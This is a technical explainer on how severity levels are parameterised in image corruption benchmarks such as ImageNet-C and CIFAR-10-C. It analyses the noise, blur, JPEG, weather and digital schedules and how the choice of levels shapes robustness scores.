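# Severity levels in image corruption benchmarks: how the parameters are set and why results depend on them

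## What a corruption benchmark measures

An image corruption benchmark measures how well a computer vision model performs on poor-quality images. Its builders take an ordinary test set of photographs with known correct answers and use software to add noise, blur the images, draw snow or fog over them, or compress them until blocks appear. They then count how many of the degraded images the model still gets right. A corruption is a function that takes in an image and returns a worse one, and it does not depend on the model being tested. Most benchmarks apply each corruption at several preset strengths, called severity levels, which are usually numbered from 1 (mildest) to 5 (harshest).

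The property under test is corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the benchmark ImageNet-C, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

The formula averages the accuracy of a classifier f over a set C of corruptions. Its accuracy under one corruption c is the probability that f still returns the correct label y after c is applied to an image x, where x and y are drawn from the distribution D of ordinary test pictures.

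Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy on corrupted images, with no attacker choosing the corruptions. Adversarial robustness, which is better known, is the model's accuracy when an attacker picks the change that most damages that particular model, within a small limit on the size of the change.

In the definition, each corruption's weight in the average approximates how often it occurs in the real world. These weights are hard to supply, and they affect the result. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of foggy pictures right and 40% of noisy ones. In a harbour where fog accounts for nine in ten corrupted pictures and noise for the rest, its robustness is 76%. With equal weights it is 60%. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer no frequency data. They chose corruptions that they consider common in natural images, and their score weights the five severity levels of each type equally, then the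 15 types equally. The score therefore depends on which severity levels they chose as well as which types.

### How ImageNet-C is built

ImageNet-C is built from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 1,000 object classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich created 15 types of corruption in four groups and applied each type to every photograph at five severity levels. This produced 75 degraded versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million test images. They also designed one extra type per group, whose purpose is discussed below.

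| Group | Types in the benchmark | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) | Speckle noise, which tends to be larger on brighter pixels |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly), zoom (the camera rushes toward the object) | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
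| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate (more or less colour) |

The corruption types are grouped loosely. Contrast, for example, is classed as a digital corruption, although Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to lighting and the object's colour. This matters little because the final score is an average over types, regardless of group.

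The severity level only partly determines the finished image. Real fog varies from day to day even when it is equally thick, so Hendrycks and Dietterich built in random variation wherever they could, and each image gets its own fog pattern. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian noise set has slight compression damage as well as noise.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles types of corruption it did not see in training. A network trained on fog will tend to do well on fog, so its fog score is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar type. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 test types and ask researchers who do it anyway to disclose it. They provide four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) for validation, so researchers can tune a method on those and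 keep the 15 for the final test.

Recent papers don't always maintain that separation. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, lists 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, the 15 plus the 4. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) also use 19 operators in the ImageNet-C style in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Two results "on ImageNet-C" may therefore cover different lists of corruptions, so it is worth checking how many each includes before comparing them.

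CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet-C applies them to a reduced ImageNet. There are also a 64 × 64 pixel edition and one in the larger input size of the Inception networks. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), reported that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger images. The corresponding passage of the 2019 version lists CIFAR-10-C among the available editions but omits this warning.

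### Why there are levels, and where their values came from

Hendrycks and Dietterich test each corruption type at five strengths and pool the results because, they say, corruptions occur at varying intensities. Gaussian noise, for example, can be harmless or ruinous depending on the amount. They describe the range as running from "negligible to pulverizing" and conclude that it lets the benchmark assess each corruption type comprehensively.

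The illustration beside that claim is a single row of pictures showing a frog under five levels of impulse noise. (The 2018 version illustrates the same sentence with a fish under pixelation.) One example doesn't show whether the range is right for fog or JPEG compression, and not all later users have accepted the highest level. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because its developers think it alters images too drastically compared with the lower levels.

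The paper gives no rule for setting the parameter values. It does not explain why there are five severity levels, how the settings for levels 1 and 5 were chosen, or how far apart the levels between them should be. The values are public in the code that re-creates the dataset, so anyone can copy them. But without a rule, someone who wants to add a comparable sixteenth corruption cannot check whether they have set its level 3 correctly.

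Later papers sometimes claim more for ImageNet-C than Hendrycks and Dietterich did. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, says ImageNet-C has "calibrated severities". Hendrycks and Dietterich may well have tuned the values carefully, by eye or by some other means, but they report no calibration.

The severity values directly affect the score. Each level of each corruption type is a separate function in the set C of the definition (the paper counts "75 distinct corruptions"), so the choice of strengths determines which corruptions are averaged. For example, a hypothetical model might have accuracies of 70, 62, 50, 34 and 19% under some blur at levels 1 to 5, for a mean of 47%. If a milder setting, on which the model reaches 74%, becomes the new level 1, and the old levels 1 to 4 become levels 2 to 5, the mean rises to 58%.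 The model and the type of blur are unchanged, so the 11-percentage-point increase comes entirely from the new severity settings.

Graded corruption tests existed before ImageNet-C, in studies that compared networks with people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, showed pictures of ten dog breeds to 15 people and three networks, at five levels of Gaussian blur (standard deviations from 2 to 10) and five of Gaussian noise (from 40 to 200). They extended the noise range well beyond that of earlier experiments because people in preliminary tests still classified accurately at 100. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used eight contrast levels, eight widths of uniform noise and 24 settings of a distortion that scrambles local image structure, and listed every value in an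 appendix. They also reported results by physical value. At a noise width of 0.1, the accuracy of the now obsolete network VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, while that of their five human observers fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. ImageNet-C replaced such physical values with an index from 1 to 5.

The index was widely adopted, and the graded format is still in use in 2026. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports results on ImageNet-C at all five levels. *COD10K-C* (2026) grades corruptions up to level 5 for camouflaged object detection, and *VLM-RobustBench* runs 42 corruptions at low, middle and high strength.

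### What the numbers 1 to 5 mean

A severity level is a label for a parameter value. For example, level 3 of a noise corruption stands for a particular spread of the noise, and level 3 of JPEG compression stands for a particular quality setting. A corruption's severity schedule is the list of parameter values for its levels, and the level number indicates only a value's position in that list.

Severity scales of this kind are ordinal, so they rank the levels without specifying the size of the steps between them. A benchmark can show that a model does worse at level 4 than at level 2 of the same blur, but calling level 4 twice as severe is meaningless unless severity is defined as a measurable quantity. Nor are levels directly comparable across corruptions. A model that performs well up to level 4 of noise but only up to level 2 of blur doesn't necessarily handle noise better, since the two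 schedules may start and stop at different points.

Becker and colleagues measured how far ImageNet-C-style images depart from their originals at each severity level, using three image quality metrics (formulas that score the difference between a degraded image and the clean one). They found that the levels were not evenly spaced in measured distortion. For some corruption types, the metrics also changed irregularly from level to level or barely kept the levels in order. These irregularities may reflect the metric rather than the severity schedule, because a metric can measure some kinds of damage poorly. Still, designers intend distortion to increase with each level, and whether it does for a given corruption needs to be checked.

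The levels are more plainly unequal across corruption types. In the original paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich list the average error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, over the five levels of each type. AlexNet gets 43.5% of the clean images wrong, compared with an average of 56.5% under the brightness corruption and 92.3% under impulse noise. If each level of brightness were as hard for AlexNet as the same level of impulse noise, the two averages would be equal, but they are 36 points apart. Because of such differences, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors when they combine everything into one score, the mean corruption error. This rescales the totals but does not change the levels themselves.

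The same corruption name and level number can mean different amounts of distortion in different software. Becker and colleagues compare two software packages that both offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5, one from the ImageNet-C line and one from research on how people perceive image quality. When applied to the same photograph, the two sets of levels differ both visibly and in measurements. The designers of the ImageNet-C levels wanted to stress a model, while the designers of the image-quality levels wanted each step to look like a similar change to a human viewer.

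Severity levels could be matched across corruptions by the change in the pixels, the damage a person sees, or the errors a model makes, but matching one does not necessarily match the others. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that look for missing people in drone photographs. Its smoke and dust reduce image contrast by almost the same amount at each of three levels (at level 3, the remaining contrast is 0.0475 and 0.0489). Yet one detector, YOLOv11, found 39.1% of the people under one of the two hazes and 5.8% under the other. The comparison is imperfect because the contrast figures come from one of the benchmark's two photo collections and the detection figures from the other, but the gap in detection is nearly sevenfold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore sensibly use their levels to order the strengths of a single corruption, and not to compare the difficulty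 of different ones.

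## What each level does to the pixels

The ImageNet-C code corrupts a picture by looking up the parameter value for the chosen level and passing it to a function that changes the pixels. Each pixel in a colour picture is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The functions take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with numbers from 0 to 255, according to *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, the PyPI description of a packaged version of the code. Most of them then divide the numbers by 255, so that 0 means none of a colour and 1 means the maximum. The noise, contrast and brightness values below use this 0-to-1 scale.

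| Corruption | What the parameter sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Light particles counted at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values replaced by 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the blurring disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
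| Motion blur | Radius and standard deviation of the streak, in pixels | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Contrast | Share of the original contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Brightness | Amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixelation | Width of the shrunken image as a share of the original | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting of the encoder | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

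Several libraries carry adapted copies of this code, so a value from one copy needs checking against others. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-Based and Event-Based Single Object Localization* (Barchid, Mennesson and colleagues, 2022) reuses the original implementation and lists its values for Gaussian noise, impulse noise, defocus blur and JPEG. *OODFace* (2024), a robustness benchmark for face recognition, lists all nine schedules. It takes most of its corruptions from the imagecorruptions package, which derives from the original repository according to the documentation of imgaug, an image-editing library. The machine learning library yamle publishes a modified copy of the whole file, with separate values for small images such as those in CIFAR-10-C. For full-size images, the three lists agree on every value they share.

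### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each colour value:

$$y = \operatorname{clip}(x + \sigma n,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here x is the original value, n is a draw from the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation from the table. Clipping sets any result below 0 (black) to 0 and any result above 1 (full brightness) to 1, because a picture cannot store values outside that range.

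One way to express the strength of this noise is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), an image quality metric based on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and degraded values. On the 0-to-1 scale it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels (dB). A lower PSNR means a larger error, and a drop of 3 dB means that the squared error has roughly doubled. Without clipping, the mean squared error of Gaussian noise is σ², so the PSNR is −20 log₁₀ σ. The table below sets this calculated value beside the average that Becker and colleagues measured on photographs from COCO, a standard object detection dataset.

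| Level | σ | Ratio to previous σ | PSNR without clipping (dB) | Measured PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | – | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

The standard deviation grows by a factor of about 1.5 from each level to the next, which lowers the unclipped PSNR by 3.2 to 3.5 dB. Level 4 has a little over twice the standard deviation of level 2 and nearly five times its squared error, so even with such regular steps, the meaning of "twice as severe" depends on the quantity chosen.

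The measured PSNR is higher than the calculated one, by 0.4 dB at level 1 and 2.2 dB at level 5, mostly because of clipping. On a pure black value, half of the random numbers are negative and are clipped back to 0, which halves the squared error and raises the PSNR by 3 dB. Clipping hardly affects a mid-grey value (x = 0.5) at level 1, but at level 5 about 19% of the random numbers would take it past 0 or 1. At that level, the PSNR is 10.0 dB for a uniformly mid-grey picture and 11.4 dB for a black one, and the measured average lies between them.

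Shot noise imitates a camera sensor that counts individual light particles. The parameter c is the expected count at full brightness. For a value x, the function draws a random count k from a Poisson distribution with mean cx and divides it by c:

$$y = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{k}{c},\ 0,\ 1\right), \qquad k \sim \text{Poisson}(cx)$$

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation of k is √(cx). Dividing by c gives the standard deviation of the result before clipping:

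$$\frac{\sqrt{cx}}{c} = \sqrt{\frac{x}{c}}$$

Fewer particles mean more noise, so the schedule falls from 60 to 3. The noise also depends on the pixel's brightness. The next table compares this noise with Gaussian noise at mid-grey and gives the brightness at which the two have equal standard deviations.

| Level | Gaussian noise, any x | Shot noise at x = 0.5 | Equal at x = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.091 | 0.38 |
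| 2 | 0.12 | 0.141 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.204 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.316 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.408 | 0.43 |

At mid-grey, shot noise is 7 to 22% stronger than Gaussian noise of the same level. It is weaker in shadows and leaves black pixels unchanged. Shot noise therefore degrades a night scene less than Gaussian noise does, and a snowfield more.

At level 5, the highest, shot noise also limits each colour channel to four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), because c = 3 and any count above 3 clips to 1. The standard deviation doesn't capture this effect. A mid-grey value becomes black 22% of the time and fully bright 19% of the time.

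Speckle noise, one of the four extra types, depends even more strongly on brightness than shot noise does. It multiplies a random number by the pixel value, so doubling a pixel's brightness doubles the speckle noise but raises shot noise by only 41%.

Impulse noise replaces some values with 0 or 1 and leaves most unchanged. It acts on each pixel's three colour values independently, so the share of pixels affected is larger than the parameter, which is the share of values replaced. At level 5 it replaces 27% of values, so only 0.73³, or 39%, of pixels keep all three values and 61% have at least one replaced. At level 1, 9% of pixels have at least one replaced.

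The three noise types damage images in different ways, but Becker and colleagues measured similar PSNR values for them at the upper levels. At level 5, PSNR is 10.6 dB for Gaussian noise, 10.5 dB for shot noise and 10.4 dB for impulse noise, and at levels 3 and 4 the three values are within 0.8 dB of one another. At levels 1 and 2, PSNR is roughly 2 dB lower for impulse noise than for the others. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't mention trying to match the noise types, so the similarity could be deliberate or could come from choosing values that looked about equally bad.

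### Blur and pixelation

When a lens is out of focus, a point of light spreads into a small disk on the sensor. Defocus blur reproduces this by replacing each pixel with an average of the pixels in a disk around it. The weights in that average form a grid called a kernel:

$$k(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1/N & \text{if } u^2 + v^2 \le r^2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here u and v are horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in pixels, r is the radius from the schedule, and N is the number of grid cells inside the disk. For the five radii, N is 29, 49, 113, 197 and 317. From level 1 to level 5, the radius grows by a factor of 3.3 and the number of pixels in each average by a factor of 11.

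A disk on a square grid has a jagged edge, which can leave artefacts in the blurred picture. The code that yamle reproduces softens this edge with an anti-aliasing step, a slight Gaussian blur applied to the kernel itself. The standard deviation of this second blur is 0.1 pixels at level 1 and 0.5 pixels at the other levels. At 0.1 pixels, neighbouring cells receive practically no weight, so the step has almost no effect. At 0.5 pixels, about 62% of each cell's weight stays in place and the rest spreads to its neighbours, which changes the kernel mainly at its rim.

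Becker and colleagues measured how PSNR changes from level 1 to level 5. For defocus blur it falls only from 24.6 dB to 20.7 dB, while for Gaussian noise it falls by almost 12 dB. Blur can only remove differences between a pixel and its surroundings. Once a small blur disk has smoothed away the fine detail, a larger one has less left to remove, and neither has any effect on a blank wall. By PSNR, level 5 of defocus blur is milder than level 2 of Gaussian noise, even though it spreads every point over 21 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. PSNR is therefore a poor guide to whether blur is worse than noise.

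Gaussian blur, another of the extra types, gives nearer pixels more weight than distant ones. Its standard deviations in ImageNet-C are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels. KADID-10k, a dataset for research on how people judge image quality, uses 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, as listed in *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify image distortions. Level 1 in ImageNet-C therefore has the same standard deviation as level 3 in KADID-10k. This probably explains why the two versions of "Gaussian blur" that Becker and colleagues illustrated differ, since the second comes from a set of distortions derived from KADID-10k.

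Motion blur spreads each pixel along a line. The radius limits the length of the streak, and the standard deviation controls how quickly the weights fade along it. From level 2 to level 4, the radius stays at 15 while the standard deviation rises from 5 to 8 to 12. In yamle's version, which replaces the original motion blur routine, the weight at the end of the streak is about 1% of the weight at the centre at level 2 and 46% at level 4. The streak looks longer at level 4 because its ends fade less, though its nominal length is the same. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) describes the level 3 setting in the image library Wand as a radius of 15, a standard deviation of 8, and a random direction within 45 degrees of horizontal.

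Zoom blur averages the picture with a series of enlarged copies of itself. The greatest enlargement rises from about 10% at level 1 to about 30% at level 5. Enlarging a picture leaves its centre in place and moves its edges the most. A 30% enlargement moves a detail at the side of a 224-pixel picture by about 34 pixels. A small object in the middle can therefore stay fairly sharp at level 5 while one in a corner becomes a long smear.

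Pixelation shrinks the picture and then enlarges it to its original size. A picture 224 pixels wide shrinks to 134 pixels at level 1 and to 56 at level 5. The schedule lists the fraction of the width that remains. The height shrinks by the same factor, so the share of pixels that remains is the square of the listed value, or 36, 25, 16, 9 and 6% at levels 1 to 5. At level 5, each block of 4 × 4 pixels in the enlarged picture is a single colour.

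### JPEG compression

A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, which is the amount of that pattern in the block. The encoder divides every coefficient by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. A decoder multiplies the whole number by the same table entry but cannot recover what the rounding removed. Larger entries mean coarser rounding, and any coefficient smaller than half its entry becomes zero. The standard table has larger entries for fine patterns, so fine detail disappears first.

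The quality setting Q controls the size of these entries. In the Python library Pillow, as *Disentangling Image Distortions in Deep Feature Space* (2020) notes, it runs from 1 to 100, with 100 the best. The widely used encoder libjpeg turns it into a percentage S by which it scales the standard table:

$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/Q & \text{if } Q < 50 \\ 200 - 2Q & \text{if } Q \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

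At Q = 50, S is 100% and the encoder uses the standard table unchanged. Above 50, each added point of quality lowers S by 2 percentage points. Below 50, S is inversely proportional to Q, so S rises by more with each point that Q drops. All five ImageNet-C values are below 50. The table shows S for each level, the resulting entry for the flat tone in brightness (16 in the standard table), and the PSNR that Becker and colleagues measured.

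| Level | Q | S | Table entry for flat tone | Measured PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 200% | 32 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 18 | 278% | 44 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 333% | 53 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 500% | 80 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 714% | 114 | 24.4 |

Two of the steps lower the quality by three points. The step from 18 to 15 raises S by 56 percentage points and lowers the PSNR by 0.5 dB, while the step from 10 to 7 raises S by 214 percentage points and lowers the PSNR by 1.1 dB. The PSNR loss per point of quality roughly triples, from 0.13 dB between levels 1 and 2 to 0.38 dB between levels 4 and 5.

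The error grows more slowly than S suggests, partly because a coefficient that is already zero cannot lose anything more. The encoder also caps table entries at 255 in ordinary JPEG files, and from level 2 onward some entries for fine patterns reach that cap.

Steps that look equal to a human viewer also require uneven steps in the JPEG quality setting. KADID-10k uses settings of 43, 36, 24, 7 and 4. *DistortBench* reports that the dataset's creators adjusted their values by hand so that visual quality would change roughly linearly across the levels, then checked the result with crowdsourced ratings. On that scale, the drop from 24 to 7 is about as noticeable as the drop from 7 to 4. Nearly the whole ImageNet-C schedule, from 25 to 7, fits inside a single KADID-10k step. This comparison is rough, because compression can look different in pictures of different sizes, but it suggests that a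 viewer might see little difference between neighbouring ImageNet-C levels.

### Schedules that mix several quantities

For every type in the opening table except motion blur, increasing the level raises or lowers one quantity. Several other schedules change more than one quantity, and some change direction partway through the levels.

Saturation, one of the extra types, is the clearest case. The function converts each pixel to hue, saturation and brightness, multiplies the saturation s by one number and adds another:

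$$s' = \operatorname{clip}(a s + b,\ 0,\ 1)$$

| Level | a | b | Effect on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Keeps 30% of the saturation |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | Keeps 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Doubles it |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | Maximum for any s of 0.18 or more |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | Maximum for any s of 0.04 or more |

Levels 1 and 2 of the saturation corruption wash the colours out until the picture is nearly grey, while level 3 makes them more vivid than in the original. At level 5 almost every coloured pixel reaches full saturation, and even a neutral grey turns reddish because the code assigns it a default hue of red. Becker and colleagues report the same PSNR for levels 1 and 3 (22.9 dB) and a worse one for level 2 (20.8 dB). They also report LPIPS, which compares a neural network's representations of two images and is higher when they differ more. By this metric, level 3 is the mildest of the five,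 at 0.083 against 0.112 for level 1. A plot of accuracy across levels 1 to 5 would therefore combine two different tests, one with reduced saturation and one with increased saturation.

Spatter simulates water on the lens at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. The water adds pale turquoise light to the picture, and the mud covers parts of it with opaque dark brown. A model that handles bright, translucent drops well may do badly with opaque patches, so a fall in accuracy between levels 3 and 4 could be due to the amount of spatter or the change of material. Measured distortion still increases with each level, as the PSNR falls steadily from 38.7 to 16.9 dB.

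The steps are uneven. Nearly 14 dB of that fall comes between levels 1 and 2, more than Gaussian noise covers in all five levels, even though the two settings look almost the same in the code. For water, the function generates random noise, smooths it, and keeps the places where it exceeds a threshold. Between levels 1 and 2, the threshold drops from 0.69 to 0.68 and the smoothing radius from 4 to 3 pixels. Less smoothing leaves higher peaks, and a lower threshold admits more of them. These small changes have a large effect because they act on the tail of the noise distribution. The calculated area that can hold water grows from about 3% of the picture at level 1 to 14% at level 2 and 24% at level 3.

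The elastic transformation produces different kinds of deformation at different levels. Its first stage tilts, shifts or stretches the whole picture by moving three anchor points at random, and its second stage pushes each pixel a short distance according to a smoothed random pattern. In the schedule reproduced by yamle, the anchor points can move by up to 10% of the picture's width at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but only 2% at levels 3 to 5. In a 224-pixel picture, the second stage typically moves pixels by about 1 pixel at level 1, almost uniformly, and by about 4 pixels at level 2, in broad waves. At levels 3 to 5 it moves them by roughly 0.8, 1.1 and 2 pixels, in a pattern so fine that neighbouring details shift in different directions.

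So the first two levels warp the whole picture, and the last three crinkle it. Only the last three closely fit Hendrycks and Dietterich's description of elastic transformations as stretching or contracting small regions. Becker and colleagues measured a PSNR of 14.4 and 12.8 dB at levels 1 and 2, then about 18.7, 18.6 and 18.2 dB at levels 3 to 5. PSNR exaggerates the damage at the first two levels because it compares pixels at the same position, and a shifted but otherwise intact object no longer lines up with the original. But LPIPS also shows the most damage at level 2 and the least at level 3. *OODFace* avoids the problem in its own elastic distortion of faces by raising a single magnitude from 0.05 to 0.12.

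Glass blur has three parameters. It blurs the picture slightly, moves pixels at random within a small neighbourhood for a set number of passes, and blurs the picture again.

| Level | Standard deviation of the blur | Maximum shift (pixels) | Passes | Measured PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 | 21.3 |
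| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 20.8 |

In glass blur, the blur grows at every level and the shift never shrinks, but the number of passes goes up and down. It drops at levels 2 and 4, the same two levels at which the PSNR measured by Becker and colleagues improves. The most likely explanation is that the missing pass offsets the larger shift, but nobody has tested the parameters separately to confirm this. LPIPS worsens at every level, rising from 0.249 to 0.491, so the two metrics order the levels differently. Some classifiers also become more accurate from one level to the next.

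The weather types combine several quantities as well. For fog, the code generates a cloudy pattern F with values from 0 to 1 and adds it to the picture with thickness t. It then scales the result back down, using the brightest value m in the original:

$$y = (x + tF)\,\frac{m}{m + t}$$

The fraction on the right also reduces the contrast of the scene behind the fog. For a picture that contains full white (m = 1), the five thicknesses of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 leave 40, 33, 29, 29 and 25% of that contrast. Levels 3 and 4 have the same thickness and differ only in a second parameter that makes the cloud pattern rougher, and their PSNR is nearly the same (12.3 and 12.2 dB).

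Frost adds a photograph of ice crystals to the picture. Barchid and colleagues write the result as ρI + ωF, where I is the picture, F is the ice, and the schedule sets the two weights. Between levels 3 and 4, the weight of the ice stays at 0.7 while that of the picture drops from 0.7 to 0.65. This order is sensible, because a fainter scene ought to be harder to recognize, but the measured PSNR misleadingly improves from 9.7 to 10.3 dB. It improves because adding ice makes most pixels too bright, and reducing the picture's weight brings them closer to their original brightness. For example, a pixel that is 0.5 in the picture and 0.6 in the ice becomes 0.77 at level 3 and 0.745 at level 4, so its error shrinks even though less of the original remains.

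Snow has seven parameters, including the amount of snow, the size of the flakes, the length of their streaks and the whitening of the background. The enlargement factor that sets flake size is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 at levels 1 to 5, so the flakes are smaller at level 5 than at level 1. PSNR is nearly the same at levels 2 and 3 (11.3 and 11.2 dB), even though level 3 replaces the many small flakes of level 2 with a different mixture of larger ones.

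### Why one setting affects pictures differently

Even a schedule that changes a single quantity does not fix the amount of damage, because the damage also depends on the picture. The contrast corruption shows this in a simple formula. It moves every value toward the picture's average μ for that colour and keeps a share c of the distance:

$$y = \mu + c\,(x - \mu)$$

The error at each pixel is therefore (1 − c)(x − μ), and the mean squared error is (1 − c)² times the variance of the pixel values. A photograph with strong light and shade has a large error, while one taken in mist has a small error because it had little contrast to lose. The mist photograph may still be harder to recognise afterwards.

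The variance cancels out when two levels of the same picture are compared, so the formula also predicts how much the PSNR drops from each level to the next. The predicted drops are 1.34, 1.16, 1.02 and 0.47 dB. Becker and colleagues measured the same drops to within 0.01 dB, which is good evidence that their code used the schedule in the opening table.

The last step is the smallest by PSNR, but it halves the remaining contrast, from 10% to 5%. An ordinary picture stores 256 shades per colour, and at level 5 the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 of them. Rounding merges shades that were distinct, and the light JPEG compression of the saved files can remove more of the remaining faint differences. LPIPS rises from 0.489 to 0.598 at this step, much more than one would expect from the change in PSNR.

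The brightness parameter rises in equal steps from one severity level to the next, but its effect differs greatly between dark and bright pictures. The function takes the brightness of each pixel, which is the largest of its three colour values, adds the parameter, and clips the result at 1. In a grey picture of a snowy hillside with brightness values from 0.60 to 0.95, the brightest pixels are clipped once the parameter exceeds 0.05. In a grey picture of a street at night with values from 0.05 to 0.35, no pixel is clipped until the parameter exceeds 0.65.

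| Level | Added | Night street | Snowy hillside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.70 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 1 everywhere |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 1 everywhere |

The night street gets lighter and looks washed out, but the differences between its pixels stay the same at every level, and subtracting the added amount would restore the original. On the hillside, clipping erases detail from more of the picture at each level, until the whole image is white at levels 4 and 5.

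At level 5, the hillside has a higher PSNR than the night street, even though nothing in the hillside picture can be recognised any more. Every pixel of the night street is off by 0.5, which gives 6 dB. The hillside pixels can rise by no more than 0.4 before they reach white, so their PSNR is about 12 dB if their original values are evenly spread. The average that Becker and colleagues report for this level, 9.4 dB, covers thousands of photographs that may resemble either case.

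## How image size and software change a level

CIFAR-10-C numbers its levels from 1 to 5, as ImageNet-C does, but its parameter values differ. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, a seventh the width of ImageNet-C images, and the same blur can make a small image unrecognizable while leaving a large one recognizable. The copy of the corruption code in yamle has separate parameter values for images up to 32 pixels wide, for 64-pixel images such as those in Tiny ImageNet-C, and for larger images.

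### The CIFAR-10-C schedules

The last column of this table shows where level 5 of CIFAR-10-C would fall in the ImageNet-C schedule.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Level 5 on the ImageNet-C scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Shot noise (particles at full brightness) | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 | Between 1 and 2 |
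| Impulse noise (share of values replaced) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Between 2 and 3 |
| Defocus blur (radius in pixels) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Milder than 1 |
| Contrast (share kept) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Between 3 and 4 |
| Brightness (amount added) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Equal to 3 |
| Pixelation (share of width kept) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Milder than 1 |
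| JPEG compression (quality) | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 | Milder than 1 |

None of these eight settings reaches level 4 of ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 is level 3 on CIFAR-10-C, level 2 in the 64-pixel schedule and level 1 on ImageNet-C. No general rule converts one edition's levels into another's. The 64-pixel schedules for contrast and brightness are identical to ImageNet-C's, but the 64-pixel schedule for JPEG ends at quality 25, which is level 1 on ImageNet-C.

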